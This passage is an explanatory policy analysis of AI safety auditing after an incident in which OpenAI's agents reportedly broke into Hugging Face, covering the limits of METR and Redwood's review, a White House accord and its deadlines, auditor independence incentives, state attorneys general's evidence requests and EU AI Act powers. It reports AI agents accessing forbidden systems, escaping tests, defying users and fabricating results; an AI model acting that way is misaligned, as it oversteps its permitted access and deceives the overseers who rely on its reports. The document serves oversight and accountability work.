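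The narrow scope is defensible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that many of the key events leading to the incident took place in that week. The team was small, had to produce something useful within weeks, and specialised in the behaviour of AI models, so asking it to audit OpenAI's management as well might have produced a worse report. OpenAI could have hired a second team to examine management. It did engage outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* doesn't describe an independent inquiry into who decided to let the tests continue.

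METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, so a fee can't explain the limits. But an unpaid investigator still needs the company's permission to enter the building and may want to be invited back after the next incident. The investigator also needs staff who are willing to talk, which is one reason the later dispute over a researcher's dismissal and his contact with METR is important.

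Redwood also states on its page that OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Every outside review should include such a statement. But it covers only what the investigators saw, so readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI withheld files from the investigators.

METR has since asked for much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could run the models involved and analyse training data. The problem goes beyond OpenAI, since METR has counted 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents defied users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results. Access to training data would have been valuable in July's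 case, because OpenAI itself says that training rewarded some of the research model's attempts to probe forbidden systems, and only someone with the training records could check how often that happened.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised outside audits in a document that President Trump also signed. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI, but the text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out nearly all its clauses.

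The accord asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
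3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This is a better structure than the voluntary assessments in the Forum's report. It covers training, where several of the recent incidents began, and the auditor's findings go to directors instead of staying with the managers who run the controls. The third layer also covers whether the controls operate in practice, which readers can't establish from a company's published documents.

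But "operating as intended" is a limited test. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all attempts to leave a sandbox, and it does, the auditor can report success even though half the attempts get through. The accord's reported clauses don't require the auditor to assess whether the controls are strong enough, or the company to publish the findings. They also don't specify which board's committee should oversee the work. At OpenAI, that could be the nonprofit's safety committee or a new committee of the corporation, and the two would differ in independence.

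The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called it a start.

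#### The deadlines

The text contained no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
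| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Most of these deadlines are for creating something, so a company can meet them before any control has operated. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of these deadlines also limits what auditors could report early on. If a company's minimum standards take effect on January 31, an auditor who wants to test six months of operation, the ordinary minimum for a Type 2 report on a company's controls, can't finish before the end of July 2027. An earlier audit would mainly provide evidence about the design of the controls, or about the controls the company had before it wrote the standards.

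The wording also changed slightly between September and December. In the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether controls work. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This may just be loose drafting, but if "monitor" is meant literally, the auditor would be operating one of the controls and so couldn't independently audit it.

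The scope isn't settled either. The companies are to monitor models "around critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, says those areas have not yet been fully defined. An auditor hired in December should get the definition in writing before agreeing to give an opinion.

The statement, as quoted, set a date for hiring auditors but did not name any. Once companies name their auditors, the contracts will be more informative than the names. Each contract should show who can dismiss the auditor, which systems the audit covers, and whether the auditor can publish a disagreement.

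#### The objection about independence

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report. If major risks were outside that scope, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped design the controls, it has assessed its own work.

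Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, as the article discloses. That interest matters when judging the proposed solution, because stricter qualifications would probably bring Schellman business and could exclude a nonprofit such as METR, which understands models well but isn't an accredited audit firm. The objection doesn't depend on Desai's motives, since the reported clauses use the word "independent" without defining it. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and warns against making audits too expensive for small developers.

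The AICPA is already trying to combine the two kinds of expertise. According to Desai, it has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to pair a SOC 2 examination with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Frequent retesting suits products that change quickly, but an auditor under the accord would also have to examine training runs and decisions that never become products.

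### When the audited company pays

Suppose an audit firm earns a fee *F* each year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for another *n* years. Reporting a serious failure raises the chance that the company will replace it by *q*. The expected cost of honesty is then

*q* × *n* × *F*

If the firm hides the failure, someone will discover this with probability *d*, and the firm will then lose an amount *L* in penalties and business from other clients. The expected cost of hiding it is *d* × *L*. The firm is financially better off hiding the failure if *qnF* is greater than *dL*.

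In an invented example, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client, would otherwise keep the work for five more years, and is 40 percentage points more likely to be dismissed if it reports a problem honestly. Honest reporting then costs the auditor an expected $4 million in fees. If concealment has a 5% chance of being discovered, it is the worse financial choice only if discovery would cost the auditor more than $80 million. At a 25% chance, that threshold falls to $16 million. Most auditors don't decide whether to lie by doing this calculation. The pressure usually affects smaller choices, such as whether to call something a deviation or a "documentation issue", and whether to ask for one more log.

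Brundage and colleagues recommend several remedies, and each changes a different part of this calculation.

*Disclosure* of financial relationships lets readers allow for the pressure, though it doesn't reduce it. A reader should know, for example, if an audit firm earns $2 million for auditing a company and $20 million for advising it. Disclosure costs little and can start immediately, so a company that signs the accord has little excuse for hiding the terms of its audit.

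*Standard terms of engagement* can make dismissal harder, which lowers *q*, and can stop a company from approaching several firms and hiring the one that seems most likely to be lenient. A fixed appointment of several years that only independent directors could end would achieve some of this.

*Cooling-off periods* apply to individuals rather than firms. An auditor who hopes to join the AI company has a reason to be lenient even if the audit firm's contract is secure, and someone who has just left the company may have to judge their own work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a waiting period for moves in either direction. Because so few people are qualified, a long wait would exclude many of those who understand the systems best. It may be more practical to bar former employees from auditing the controls they worked on, and to apply the full wait only to whoever leads the audit.

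*Accreditation* sets a minimum level of competence and gives an auditor something to lose. The paper proposes a programme with tiers and specialties, so that a firm might qualify to audit security but not biological risk. Accreditation raises *L* only if somebody is willing to withdraw the accreditation.

*An overseer of auditors* would raise *d* by inspecting their work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an audit firm's accreditation.

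Financial auditing offers a partial test of these ideas. Public-company auditors in the United States already have to register with the PCAOB and follow independence rules, but their clients still pay them. The PCAOB's 2013 alert shows that qualified firms under these rules still took shortcuts, such as relying on interviews alone. Shareholders could not have spotted the shortcuts by reading the finished opinion, but inspectors found them because they had a right to open the auditors' files. This suggests that inspection matters more than accreditation, though inspection reports can't show how many failures the inspectors missed or how much worse the work would have been without accreditation.

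No comparable body inspects audits of frontier AI safety. While one is being built, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good the audits and auditors are. They also say it is urgent to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. For instance, developers might pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body would assign auditors and pay them from it. The companies would still bear the cost but couldn't reward a lenient auditor.

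Changing how auditors are paid would have made little difference to METR and Redwood's review, because METR didn't take OpenAI's money. Standard terms of engagement would have mattered more. They could have specified that, after a serious incident, the auditor chooses which period to examine, sees the first written record of every warning, and returns after three months to test the fixes.

### Evidence that companies have to keep or hand over

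A voluntary auditor whose request is refused can complain, qualify the report or resign. Public authorities have stronger options, but they often start by sending a letter.

On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the Hugging Face intrusion. They asked the company to preserve 11 classes of records and warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing, and asked it to stop internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it can run them safely.

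The request reaches most of what METR and Redwood's review left out:

| Subject | METR and Redwood's review | The attorneys general's request |
|---|---|---|
| The July intrusion | In scope, for the agents' behaviour | All related records |
| Earlier incidents | Incidents from training out of scope | Records of any earlier unauthorised access by an OpenAI model |
| OpenAI's own investigation | Out of scope | Records of any internal review, and of public statements |
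| Controls on evaluations | Planned repairs out of scope | Every policy, procedure and practice for keeping evaluations safe |
| Internal objections | Outside the review's focus on behaviour | Concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards |

METR and Redwood's investigators read some of the evidence and published conclusions, whereas the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep the evidence. That request gives them no right to read any of it, which would take OpenAI's cooperation or a legal demand such as a subpoena. Their letter relies on press reports, including the anonymous allegation that someone had disconnected monitoring systems, and says only that OpenAI "may have violated" the law. It is the start of an inquiry and shouldn't be treated as a finding.

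A preservation request also can't recover records that have already been deleted. OpenAI's staff had wiped the agents' message board in early July, when they rebuilt the service it used, so investigators would have to rely on whatever copies and logs survived for the earlier messages. The best protection is a retention rule that applies before anything goes wrong, with copies of the important logs kept outside the company's control.

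Private lawsuits can compel evidence too. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in a San Francisco court over the intrusion. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed the value of this by producing the sworn testimony about how often the safety committee had asked for delays. But litigation is slow, the parties can settle, and a judge may keep trade secrets sealed.

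The European Commission has more direct powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access through the programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

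The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company might argue that the Commission can't demand records about an unreleased prototype. The power to demand evidence is also of little use to officials who don't know what to ask for. Someone has to know, for example, that a scheduling system lists every evaluation, or that a gap in a sensor's signals might mean a disconnected monitor. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for this expertise.

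The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They would probably come from the same small field as the auditors companies hire, and some may have worked for those companies, so disclosure and cooling-off rules would still be necessary. But the Commission would choose the experts and set their questions, and the developer couldn't end the evaluation by declining to invite them back.
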